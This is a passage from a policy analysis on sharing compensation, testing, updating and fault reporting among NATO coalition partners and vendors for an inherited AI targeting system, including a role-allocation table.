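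Coalition members could agree on a similar formula before an operation. One country would pay the victims promptly, without admitting legal fault, and the others would reimburse it for their shares. In the shed case, countries A, B and C might each pay a third of €4 million by default. If country A had known about the wrong dates and said nothing, its share could rise to €2 million, with the others paying €1 million each. The extra charge would give its officials a reason to report faults early. The country where the bombs fell shouldn't pay anything, because charging the host a share makes sense in a peacetime exercise but not when compensating bereaved families.

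The United States would probably resist paying a share for every strike in which an ally used its software, and it could respond by sharing less software. A small ally that had sent one officer and no aircraft might find a one-third share too much. The countries could set a cap, or base the shares on what each one contributed to the operation. Agreeing on these numbers would be much easier before a strike had killed anyone.

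### Who should do what?

The table lists each party's role in managing an inherited AI system. "Exists" means that current rules or practice already give the party that role, at least in some commands, and "proposed" means that the role would need a new agreement or contract. The entries for MSS NATO differ because NATO's own agency bought the system.

| Task | Procuring partner | Receiving partner | Headquarters | Vendor |
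|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Exists: chooses and buys the system | Exists for NATO purchases: can object. Proposed elsewhere: comments on the requirements before purchase | Exists for MSS NATO: sets the requirements | Exists: offers the product. Proposed: agrees that the buyer may share test evidence with allies |
| Testing | Exists: tests for its own uses. Proposed: shares error rates and test designs | Exists: checks the outputs it can see. Proposed: runs local trials and pools the results | Exists: tries the system in exercises. Proposed: coordinates pooled trials | Exists: tests its product. Proposed: supports allies' trials |
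| Updating | Exists: approves updates to its own version. Proposed: gives 14 days' notice of major changes | Proposed: tests major changes and can suspend a function | Exists for MSS NATO: controls updates. Proposed: practises working without a suspended function | Exists: writes the updates. Proposed: lists every change that could affect results |
| Approval of strikes | Exists: decides for its own forces | Exists: applies caveats and can veto the use of its own forces | Exists: approves targets within its delegated authority. Proposed: has independent staff run each country's tests of its encoded caveats | Proposed: builds filters that can refuse but never consent |
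| Reporting | Proposed: reports serious faults within 72 hours | Proposed: reports the errors it finds on the same terms | Exists: collects reports after operations. Proposed: keeps a shared log of AI incidents | Proposed: reports faults to every government using the system |
| Compensation | Exists: pays under Article VIII for peacetime damage by its visiting forces. Proposed: pays a share when its software contributes to harm | Exists: pays under Article VIII for its own visiting forces. Proposed: pays an agreed share for combat harm abroad | Exists: comes under NATO's waivers and claims rules. Proposed: supplies the records needed to divide the cost | Exists: owes only what its contract or national law requires. Proposed: reimburses governments for faults it concealed |
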